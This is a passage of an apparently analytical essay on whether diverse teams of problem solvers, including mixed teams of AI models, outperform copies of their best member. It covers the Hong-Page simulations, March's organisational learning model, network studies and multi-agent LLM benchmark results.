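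These replies show that the corrected theorem is valid, which Thompson accepted, but they do less to show that it is informative. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the simulation, whose result has held up when others repeated it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran it on 1,000 random rings with teams of nine. The random team won on 97.6% of them, averaging 94.82 against the other team's 92.53.

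### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson had reproduced the simulation too, but she explained it differently. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm, and she thought the random team benefited from this rather than from its diversity. To test this, she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure. Every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

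Hong and Page's measure compares two agents' lists position by position. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in every position, so they count as completely diverse, even though both agents use the same three steps. A team can therefore get a perfect diversity score even if it can reach very few points.

Daniel Singer, who later co-wrote *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, answered Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, he showed that teams that are diverse by some other measures are clearly stronger than random ones. Grim and colleagues favour coverage, which is how many of the available step sizes a team has among its members. They built teams with the widest possible coverage, without any random selection, and these teams significantly outperformed the random ones.

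Thompson's own data fit this explanation. In the lists she printed, the ten best agents from one of her runs use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes, while ten random agents use 19. On Hong and Page's measure, the two teams are much closer, at 120 and 131 points. Choosing agents at random is therefore an easy way to cover many step sizes, but a designer who knows which differences matter can do better by choosing agents deliberately.

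### When the experts win

The values on Hong and Page's ring have no pattern, so an agent that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. In one of Grim and colleagues' runs, all nine top agents used steps 4 and 12, but on the next two rings none of the top nine used either. Grim and colleagues suggest that such agents are better described as lucky than able. An expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

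To model expertise, they made the ring smoother by giving random values to only some of the points and joining these with straight lines, so that good answers tended to lie near other good answers. The *smoothness factor* is the average distance between the points given random values. With steps of up to 12, random teams won when the factor was low, and teams of the best performers won once it passed 4. The best performers' lead was small. At a factor of 6, their teams scored 0.760 out of a possible 1, and the random teams scored 0.756.

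On smooth rings, skill carried over from one ring to another because the same two steps were useful almost everywhere. A step of 1 lets an agent climb a slope to its top, and a step of 12 lets it jump across a valley. At a smoothness factor of 5, each of these steps appeared in 99.5% of the top agents' lists. For the same reason, ten copies of a good AI model may be a sensible team if the work resembles problems on which the model has already done well.

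Diversity regained its advantage when the agents had more methods to choose from. At a smoothness factor of 8, random teams won again once steps could be as long as 24. As a rough rule, they won when the longest possible step was at least three times the smoothness factor. Random teams also tended to do better than teams of the best performers when teams were larger, and worse when they were smaller. Teams that mixed random agents with the best performers did better in many respects than teams of either kind alone.

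How the agents worked together also mattered. In a *tournament*, all members search from the same point, and the team moves to the best point that anyone finds. Tournaments helped random teams considerably, although Hong and Page had reported that their findings did not seem to depend on whether agents worked in turn or at the same time. In Wu's (2024) model in *Better than best*, groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one.

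Critics disagree about how much these results show. Romaniega changed some of the theorem's assumptions, such as the use of copies, and derived an opposite theorem in which ability trumps diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated and analysed Hong and Page's models and judged them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They wrote that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. At most, the ring model proves that a team of weaker agents *can* win, and Grim and colleagues' variations suggest what to look for in a real problem.

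### Averaging guesses

In Page's *Making the Difference*, the benefit of diversity in problem solving comes from "superadditivity", which means that tools can achieve more in combination than separately. On the ring, one agent's step takes the team to a place where another agent's step becomes useful. A group that averages its guesses does not build on anyone's work in this way. For such groups, Page relies on an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

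squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses.

It holds because each member's error splits into two parts. If θ is the true value, gᵢ a member's guess and ḡ the mean guess, the error is gᵢ − θ = (gᵢ − ḡ) + (ḡ − θ). Squaring both sides and averaging over the members shows that the average squared error equals the variance of the guesses plus (ḡ − θ)². The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives the identity.

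Suppose the true value is 100 and three agents guess 80, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 900, which average 466.7. The mean guess is 106.7, and the variance around it is 422.2. The squared error of the mean guess is the average squared error minus the variance, or 466.7 − 422.2 ≈ 44.4. The best guesser has a squared error of 100, so the group does better than its best member.

The identity guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error, so the group can still do worse than its best member. If the middle agent had guessed 101 instead of 110, the mean would have been 103.7, with a squared error of 13.4, while the best guesser's squared error would have been 1.

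Adding people who disagree does not necessarily reduce a group's error, even though the identity subtracts variance, because a new member changes both terms on the right. If a fourth agent joins the original three and guesses 180, the group's diversity, measured by variance, roughly triples from 422.2 to 1,325. But the average squared error rises even more, from 466.7 to 1,950. The mean is now 125, and its squared error has risen from 44.4 to 625. Romaniega accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using the identity to argue for diversity.

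The three original agents are 6.7 too high on average, so a fourth guess brings the mean closer to the true value if it lies between 53.3 and 106.7. A guess of 60 is less accurate than any of the original three, but it brings the mean to 95 and cuts the squared error to 25. Adding a guess of 108 instead raises the mean to 107 and the squared error to 49, even though 108 is more accurate than any of the original guesses. Nobody can use this rule in advance, because it requires knowing the true value. A company would have to check past forecasts to see whether the candidate tends to be wrong in the opposite direction from the group.

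### Specialists and generalists

Hong and Page's agents differ in how they search, whereas *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) varies how much agents understand of one another's work. Each team had to find good values for 32 variables, divided equally among its members, so an agent in a team of eight controlled four. An agent judged its choices using only its own variables and those of the agents it could interpret. Specialists could interpret few other agents, while generalists could interpret many.

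The researchers ran about 1.7 million trials, using teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents, 18 patterns of links, 30 mathematical tasks and four limits on how far an agent could search in one step. The agents were standard optimisation algorithms, not language models.

Averaged over all tasks, the pattern of links made a difference of only about 0.07 standard deviations. The kind of task mattered more. Teams of generalists did better when the hard part was generating new solutions, choosing among options or coordinating actions. Specialists did better on negotiating tasks, where agents have conflicting goals, if a few generalists mediated between them. The estimated effect of having more links was +1.60 standard deviations for coordinating and −0.55 for negotiating, but these estimates include the effect of the task type itself, so they do not isolate the contribution of the links.

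The search limits could reverse the result. These are the scores for teams of eight:

| How far an agent can search per step | No agent interprets another | Every agent interprets all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a variable's range | 0.956 after 11 steps | 0.896 after 14 steps |
| 1% | 0.937 after 76 steps | 0.873 after 59 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.628 after 97 steps | 0.674 after 91 steps |

Meluso and colleagues explain this by the number of variables an agent has to consider. When agents search widely, every extra colleague adds variables to a space that is already hard to sample. When they search very narrowly, the extra information helps an agent tell which direction improves its solution. The pattern held for two other optimisation algorithms but not for agents that moved at random, where it reversed when the search was wide.

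The study offers little evidence on whether a team beats its best member, because it had no lone agent as a comparison and all members of a team ran the same algorithm. It does suggest that agents with different jobs need not all follow one another's work in detail, and may do better on some tasks if they don't.

### What a group needs in order to beat its best member

A group can outperform its best member only if the others have something to add. If the best member almost always finds the right answer, or if the others only solve problems that it can solve too, the group can at most match it. In some tasks, such as a relay race, the members' efforts simply add up, and Mayo-Wilson notes that a relay coach should pick the fastest runners. The Independent Institute's review of Page's *The Difference* points out that Page limits his claim to problems that no single solver always gets right,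 and that how far diversity beats ability in practice is an empirical question.

The group must also recognise a better answer when one of its members finds it. This is easy on the ring, since every agent sees the same values. Suppose instead that one agent solves 80% of problems and another independently solves 60%. At least one of them is right 92% of the time. If the team can test answers, for example by running a program, it can solve all 92%. If it can't, and picks at random when only one agent is right, it solves 70%, which is worse than the stronger agent alone. To beat the stronger agent, the team has to pick the correct answer in more than about 73% of the cases where only one agent is right, since always trusting the stronger agent would achieve that rate.

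A group can outperform its best member only if the weaker members aren't too far behind. On Hong and Page's ring, the worst agent was only three points behind the best, and no agent could make the team's position worse. Members of real teams differ more in ability, and they can talk one another out of a right answer. For two unbiased forecasters with uncorrelated errors, a plain average beats the better forecaster only when the worse one's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30.

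Finally, the group has to beat its best member at matched compute, a test that the ring simulation does not apply.

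## Why might a diverse system produce less at first and more later?

A company that runs ten different AI agents faces the disadvantages of their differences from the first day, but many of the benefits come only after events such as a dead end, a disaster or a change in the market. Until then, a uniform system can look like the better choice.

### Learning too quickly

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) divides an organisation's efforts into *exploitation*, getting better at what it already does, and *exploration*, trying things that may not work. The two compete for the same money and time. The returns from exploitation are "positive, proximate, and predictable", while those from exploration are uncertain, distant and often negative. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore drift towards exploitation. It may get so good at an inferior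 method that a better one it has hardly practised looks worse.

March simulated this with 50 people and an organisational "code", which is like a handbook of official beliefs. The world consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Each person starts with a random belief, or no belief, about every fact, and the handbook starts blank. In each period, for each belief in the handbook that a person doesn't share, that person adopts it with probability p₁. The handbook is also updated from the people whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the handbook's. If k more of these people disagree with the handbook about a fact than agree with it, that entry stays the same with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, that probability is 0.125, so the entry will probably change.

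Nobody in the model observes the world directly, so mistakes spread between people and the handbook along with truths. Eventually the people and the handbook agree on everything and learning stops, whether or not they are right. People's final beliefs were more accurate when they learned slowly from the handbook, and by far the most accurate when the handbook was also updated quickly from their beliefs. Slow learning helps because the handbook can be improved only by people who disagree with it, and fast learners adopt its beliefs before their own can be used to improve it.

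A mixture of fast and slow learners also ended up with more accurate beliefs than a uniform group with the same average speed. But while beliefs were still improving, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement and the fast learners got most of the benefit. March therefore saw no obvious incentive for anyone to learn slowly while others learned fast. Such a mixture is easier to arrange with AI agents, because a designer can block some of them from reading the shared notes for a while.

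March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping per period. Once everyone agrees, their beliefs stay fixed while the facts keep changing. On average, their advantage over guessing shrinks by 4% per period, so half is gone after 17 periods. In the simulation, the handbook's accuracy first rose and then fell to the level of chance. When March gave each person a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the handbook stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they were right on some points where the handbook was wrong.

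In a stable world where people already learned slowly, more turnover made the handbook less accurate after 20 periods, because the organisation lost knowledge before it could use it. The model also assumes that the organisation can identify whose beliefs are more accurate when it updates the handbook, but a company may not know this about its agents.

### Sparse networks and rival ideas

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman used a simulation to study how the links between people affect a search for good answers. They compared a group in which every agent could see all the others' solutions with one in which each agent could see only its neighbours'. Good early solutions spread quickly through the fully connected group and gave it a lead. But its agents soon all settled on the same mediocre solution, and the sparsely connected group overtook it.

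Singer and Garzino Demo combine this result with work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010) to argue that closely connected, uniform groups amplify their earliest results. They think a diverse community, especially one made of semi-independent clusters, keeps considering rival hypotheses long enough to test them properly.

Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Five hospitals each give the new treatment to ten patients. If they pool their results and abandon the new treatment when fewer than 25 of the 50 patients recover, they wrongly abandon it about 6% of the time. If each hospital decides alone and abandons it when fewer than five of its ten patients recover, each has a 17% chance of making that mistake. So at first, patients do slightly worse on average when the hospitals decide separately.

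The pooled group's mistake is harder to correct, though, because once all five hospitals have abandoned the new treatment, they collect no more results that could show them the mistake. The chance that five separate hospitals all abandon it is about one in 8,000. Any hospital that keeps using it will collect more results, which the others can learn from later.

Close links can also reduce experimentation. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) presents a model in which people who can learn from their neighbours' successes experiment less themselves, so denser networks produce less information in total. People are still best off at an intermediate density rather than a very low one, because a discovery is of little use to the group until it spreads.

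The best-known human experiment contradicted Lazer and Friedman. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) describes 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Groups in efficient networks, where information travels fast, outperformed those in inefficient ones, even though the problem had the features thought to favour inefficient networks.

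Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that both results can occur on the same problem, depending on how agents copy each other. They simulated 100 agents over 200 steps. Each agent looked at the solutions of a few contacts and considered either the highest-scoring or the most common one. If that solution beat its own, the agent adopted it. Otherwise, it changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if the score improved.

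On problems with many local peaks, inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best contact, as Lazer and Friedman's agents had done, but efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution. Copying the best contact spreads a solution fast, so sparse links help by slowing the spread. Copying the most common solution is already slow, so dense links help a rare good solution spread. Copying the most common of just three solutions gave the best long-run results, while copying the best contact gave the highest scores early on. Agents that searched alone also did poorly in the long run, because they could not share what they found.

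Mason and Watts's participants seem to have behaved more like the second kind of agent. They were disproportionately likely to adopt a solution when two or three of their contacts already had it. People in the efficient networks also explored more than those in the inefficient ones, the opposite of what the theory of premature agreement predicts. Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge they do not know exactly which strategies the participants used, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

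A later experiment supported the case for sparse networks. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) randomly assigned people in a data science competition to a team with an efficient or an inefficient network, and gave both teams the same problem. The team with the inefficient network did significantly better in every trial.

What people exchange matters too. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which agents can copy finished solutions or combine their different skills to reach solutions that none could find alone. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense ones did better when they mostly collaborated. Groups in dense networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports experiments with 16-person networks in which dense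 clustering led people to gather more diverse information but produce less diverse theories. These results suggest that a company should let its agents share evidence early and proposed answers late.

These models support only part of the case for diverse systems. The agents in Lazer and Friedman's model, and in Barkoczi and Galesic's, had the same abilities but held different solutions at a given moment. Ten copies of one AI model could get a similar benefit by working apart for a while before comparing answers. Agents with different training have an advantage over the copies only if they start from, or can reach, solutions that the copies would not.

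### When output compounds

Suppose a company reinvests everything it earns. Method X doubles its capital in nine periods out of ten, but leaves 1% of it in the tenth. Method Y multiplies it by 1.2 every period. The company could also put half its capital into each method and split the total evenly again after every period. This mix multiplies the capital by (2 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6 in an ordinary period and by (0.01 + 1.2)/2 = 0.605 in a bad one.

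| | X | Y | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in an ordinary period | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Multiplier in a bad period | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.605 |
| Capital after nine ordinary periods, starting from 1 | 512 | 5.2 | 68.7 |
| Capital after one bad period as well | 5.1 | 6.2 | 41.6 |
| Long-run growth factor per period | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Average output per period if nothing carries over | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

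The long-run growth factor is the tenth root of the product of ten periods' multipliers. For X it is (2⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 1.18. X beats the mix in nine periods out of ten, but one bad period erases the lead it gains in about 18 ordinary periods. The mix also grows faster than Y, even though Y never has a bad period.

Most of that gain comes from splitting the capital again each period. If the company divided it once and then left the halves alone, it would have about 5.7 after ten periods instead of 41.6. Rebalancing takes money out of X while X is doing well, so a manager who judges by recent results will be tempted to stop.

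The mix loses its advantage if output adds up instead of compounding. For example, a help desk that answers few questions in March can still answer the usual number in April. If each period starts again with one unit of resources, X produces 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.80 units on average and the mix produces 1.50, so the company should use X. Hedging matters more when a failure destroys something that later work depends on, such as a company's customer base or its only copy of its records.

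The failure must also be severe. With the other numbers unchanged, the mix grows faster than X only if a bad period destroys more than about 91% of X's capital. If it destroyed half, X would grow by a factor of 1.74 per period and the mix by 1.50. If the same shock also reduced Y to 1% of its capital, the mix would not protect against it.

### Partners that take time to fit

A diverse system can also improve because its parts gradually come to complement one another, as plant species tended to do in the grassland experiments. Similarly, an AI team might improve as its managers learn which agent to trust with which task. Suppose a single system completes 100 tasks a month, while a new team completes 80 in its first month and increases its monthly output by five until it reaches 120. The team first outperforms the single system in month six, but it starts that month 50 tasks behind in total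 and doesn't catch up until the end of month nine. A six-month trial would show that the team had completed fewer tasks, even though it was working faster by the end.

If the single system also improves by five tasks a month, the team never catches up. Replacing a base model may also keep the team from catching up, because the managers must then learn what the new model does well.

### What diversity costs

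Coordination is the most obvious reason for lower output, and the effort it takes can grow faster than the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Suppose each agent spends 5% of its effort following each of its colleagues. In a team of ten, each agent spends 45% of its effort this way, so the team does the work of 5.5 agents. In a team of twenty, each spends 95%, and the team does the work of one. A coordinator can reduce the number of colleagues each agent has to follow, but its mistakes then affect everyone.

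Agents that differ also have to translate for one another. A legal model and a programming model may use the same word differently, and a summary passed between them can lose information. Agents that work separately to avoid copying one another will duplicate some work. If ten agents each choose at random among ten approaches, they will try only 6.5 of them on average. Assigning one approach to each agent prevents the overlap, but somebody has to know the approaches in advance.

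Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to avoid most of these drawbacks for two reasons. AI models with different training do not resent one another, and they can explore many approaches in parallel, so exploration that would delay human research by years takes them little computation.

The argument is convincing about resentment, and AI agents also have no careers to protect, so a designer can assign some of them to ideas that will probably fail. The argument is weaker about coordination, because agents still have to read one another's messages and settle disagreements, which uses computation that a single system could spend on the task. Parallel work gives diverse teams no advantage over copies of one model, which can run in parallel just as easily. Nor can parallel work speed up a laboratory test that takes six months.

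Some of the inefficiency is part of Singer and Garzino Demo's own designs. One design is a hierarchy in which a lead agent divides up the work, resolves conflicts and combines the results. Another is an artificial scientific community, where separate groups replicate one another's findings and some pursue unlikely hypotheses. They prefer this looser structure for innovation because a cautious lead agent might suppress a strange idea before anyone developed it. But replication deliberately repeats work, and Singer and Garzino Demo expect most of the risk-takers to fail. Whether the inefficiency is negligible therefore has to be measured, and experiments with AI teams have measured some of it.

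### When the long run never arrives

If conditions are stable and the problem is simple, a diverse system may never recover its early losses. On problems with a single peak, all of Barkoczi and Galesic's strategies eventually found the best solution, and copying the best contact found it fastest. Stable conditions alone do not rule out a later gain, however. March's slow learners ended up with more accurate beliefs even when the facts never changed, because fast learners agreed before they had learned all they could from one another.

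A short horizon also favours the uniform system. Suppose each period in the compounding example has a 10% chance of being bad. There is a 35% chance that the first ten periods are all good, in which case X is ahead of the mix by 1,024 to 110. The chance that X is ahead falls to about 11% after 50 periods and 6% after 100. An owner who plans to sell the company after ten periods might reasonably accept the risk, especially if somebody else will bear the later loss.

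A company using the mix may lose to competitors before the mix pays off. After nine ordinary periods, a competitor using X has more than seven times as much capital, and it could buy the company or take its customers before the bad period comes.

Competition can favour variety too. March showed that when performance follows a bell curve and only first place counts, an organisation with one equally variable rival gains from a higher average but not from a wider spread of results. The spread matters more as the number of rivals grows, so several independent projects may then have a better chance of winning than one coordinated effort, even if their average result is lower. A group that averages its members' answers loses this advantage because averaging removes the extreme results.

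Even a group that makes the winning discovery may not keep the reward. If the discovery is easy to copy, the owner of a uniform system can wait for it and adopt it, much as March's fast learners profited from the slow ones. The rival would then benefit without spending any of the resources that the diverse group put into its successful and failed attempts.

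## Do mixed teams of AI models outperform copies of one model?

AI teams are much easier to experiment on than meadows or companies, because a developer can replace one model and leave everything else unchanged. Most of the experiments measure performance on a fixed set of tasks, with no shocks. Under these conditions, a mixed team usually beats copies of its average member, but it beats copies of its best member less often and by a smaller margin.

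### Four ways to combine agents

In a *vote*, each agent answers separately and the most common answer wins. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

In a *debate*, the agents also start by answering separately. Each one then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a revised answer. After a set number of rounds, the team usually votes. Agents can correct each other's mistakes this way, but a mistake stated confidently can also spread.

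One model can instead merge the team's answers, which works for essays and other free-form text. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged several models in layers, so that each model reads all the previous layer's answers before writing its own. Their team of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

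A manager agent can divide a task into parts, give each part to a specialist, check the results and combine them. Each specialist needs to read only the material for its own part, but depends on the manager to divide the task sensibly.

These methods differ in cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers from one agent would use as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, if each agent reads only the previous round's answers, the number is

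KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. The first term covers the agents' own prompts and answers, and the second covers reading one another's. If five agents debate for two rounds and the prompts are as long as the answers, r is 0.5 and the total is 10 + 10 = 20. At matched compute, the five debaters should therefore compete against one model that answers 20 times.

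Comparisons with a single answer have made debate look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results for 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. But a vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times.

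### Two diverse agents against sixteen copies

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* contains some of the strongest evidence for mixing. The researchers used three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, science, formal logic and medicine. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. The teams had one of four levels of diversity:

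| What differs among the agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones, voting | Same, debating | Best accuracy at any size, voting | Same, debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 | 12 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Models | 4 | 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Models and personas | 2 | 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

When they voted, two fully diverse agents were right 67.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. Teams of identical agents improved little beyond four agents, while diverse teams kept improving up to about eight. Personas alone raised the best accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but they added more than five points when the models also differed. This weakly supports Singer and Garzino Demo's view that personas on a single model can provide the benefits of diversity.

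The researchers call each independent line of reasoning an *effective channel*. In their model, a correct answer depends on many pieces of evidence, and each new channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece. After K channels, the average remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − α)ᴷ of the original. If α = 0.3, at most 70% of the uncertainty remains after one channel, 49% after two and 24% after four. Copies of one model mostly repeat the same line of reasoning, so adding more of them soon stops increasing K.

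To estimate K, the researchers turned each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how many distinct directions these lists covered. The estimate is 1 if the agents reason alike and equals the number of agents if their reasoning has nothing in common. On a set of science questions, it rose from 1.20 for identical agents to only 1.52 for fully diverse ones, while accuracy when the agents voted rose from 81.3% to 87.5%.

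Team size and type of diversity explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the estimate of K raised this to 21%, and adding only the diversity among agents that answered correctly raised it to 39%. Diversity among the wrong answers added almost nothing. But the 39% is hard to interpret, because a team with more correct agents also has more correct answers that can differ.

The comparison with sixteen copies does not meet the best-member standard because the researchers averaged the scores of three single-model teams, one for each model. For formal logic, they also published each model's scores separately. In debates among eight agents with personas, the mixed team scored 53.2% and the best single-model team scored 38.9%. But debating had lowered the scores of the Qwen and Llama teams, and eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% by voting without debating.

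When all teams voted, the mixed team scored between 1.6 percentage points lower and 4.0 points higher than the best single-model team, depending on team size. The test has 126 questions, so four points is about five questions. This comparison slightly favours the single-model teams, because the best one was chosen after the results were known. Even so, the mixed team's advantage over its best member was much smaller than its advantage over its average member.

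### When quality outweighs variety

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether merging works because the answers come from different models. They repeated the Mixture-of-Agents experiment with six models, then replaced those models' answers with six answers from the strongest model, WizardLM-2. The same model merged the answers in both cases. WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% alone, the mixed team 59.1%, and the team of WizardLM-2 copies 65.7%. The other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9% alone, so most of the mixed team's answers came from much weaker models.

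The researchers then tried thirteen mixtures of three models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. On each of three benchmarks, six answers from the specialist in that subject beat every mixture. The lead over the best mixture was 3.8 points for code, 0.8 for mathematics and only 0.1 for general knowledge.

To separate quality from variety, Li and colleagues compared about 70 sets of answers on each benchmark. They fitted the equation

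score = a × quality + b × diversity + constant,

where quality is the average accuracy of the models that supply the answers. They measured quality and diversity in standard deviations. Both improved the score, but quality mattered more. If a company swaps in a model that lowers average quality by one standard deviation, the swap pays only if it raises diversity by more than a/b standard deviations:

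| Benchmark | a (quality) | b (diversity) | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | 4.72 | 2.84 | 1.7 |
| Code | 4.55 | 1.42 | 3.2 |

These ratios apply to a few small models and assume straight-line effects, so they are at most a rough guide.

Mixing did slightly better when questions from all three benchmarks arrived in random order, with nothing to show which benchmark each came from. Six answers from the best all-round model scored 59.69%, and two of the thirteen mixtures beat this, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. A system that sent each question to the right specialist would have scored 62.73%, about three points more than the all-round model. That system is also diverse, because it keeps three different models, though only one works on each question. In this experiment, dividing the questions among different models would have helped far more than merging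 their answers.

Adding a new model to a team is more useful if it is about as good as the models already there. After Li and colleagues merged 30 answers from one model, adding a different model of similar ability raised accuracy by about two points, while adding one that was about five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

To use copies of the best model, a company also has to know which model is best. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 66% alone on the general knowledge test. Six merged Llama answers scored 71.3%, six merged Qwen answers scored 69.0%, and three of each merged together scored 70.7%. A company that didn't know which model was better would therefore score slightly higher on average with the mixture than with six answers from a model picked at random.

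### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

In these experiments, each agent answered a self-contained question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied longer tasks in which agents use tools and react to the results. It tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five structures. Each structure had the same prompts and tools, and to keep the total budget equal, a lone agent could take more steps than each member of a team. Most teams used a single base model, so the study is mainly about how agents are organised, not about mixing models.

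| Task | Success of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and a manager then combines their findings. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered less.

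Crafting in the game is sequential. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up part of the budget without adding information.

Kim and colleagues also traced how errors spread. In the structure they call *independent*, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. *Decentralised* agents debate, *centralised* agents report to a manager, and agents in *hybrid* teams report to a manager and also message each other directly.

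| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Success per token, single agent = 100 | Error amplification in the record of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20 | 5.1 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work the independent teams' coordination failures caused, not of how many times more wrong answers they gave. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. A team that voted might have done better, since voting removes some errors that remain when outputs are joined.

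Teams with a manager were best at catching forgotten information. Their agents overlooked an earlier fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for agents under a manager alone.

### What coordination costs

The figures for success per token are hard to reconcile with the claim of equal budgets. If every structure had used the same number of tokens, success per token would be roughly proportional to success, and a manager's team would score close to 100 in the table instead of 32. The limits on steps therefore probably did not equalise the number of tokens the agents read and wrote. If so, the test favoured the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains less so.

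Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. They concluded that, at a fixed budget, agents have too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a larger most efficient size for building web applications, with tokens per agent lowest at about eight agents, although total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

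Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, attributes much of the overhead of using several agents to moving context between them, since each handover can lose evidence and add something to check. Liu compared seven forms of organisation on 8,000 tasks and measured their efficiency as quality times the chance of success, reduced by cost. For free-text debate, the most efficient number of agents was one, regardless of how correlated the agents' errors were. With the most structured form of communication, it was between five and ten.

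Liu's data on debate come from a simulation with synthetic tasks, and the result follows from the gains and costs the simulation assigns to each form. Liu also ran real models on tasks such as software repair and legal review, but did not test debate with them. Each form had only eight or twelve runs per group of models. Among the commercial models, agents that shared a record of the task and its evidence scored slightly higher for quality than a single agent (94.1 against 92.0), but the single agent scored far higher for efficiency (81.4 against 45.1).

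A different experiment with real models gave a team and a single agent the same number of model calls. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, both had a success rate of 73.9%.

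### Mixing models within a budget

Mixing can still help if the models suit different jobs. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tests this by giving two roles to two different models. Suppose a team made only of model A solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task, and a team made only of model B solves 60% at $3 per task. A company that sends half its tasks to each team solves 50% at an average of $2 per task. A mixed pair that costs $2 per task needs to solve more than 50% to be better than splitting the tasks this way.

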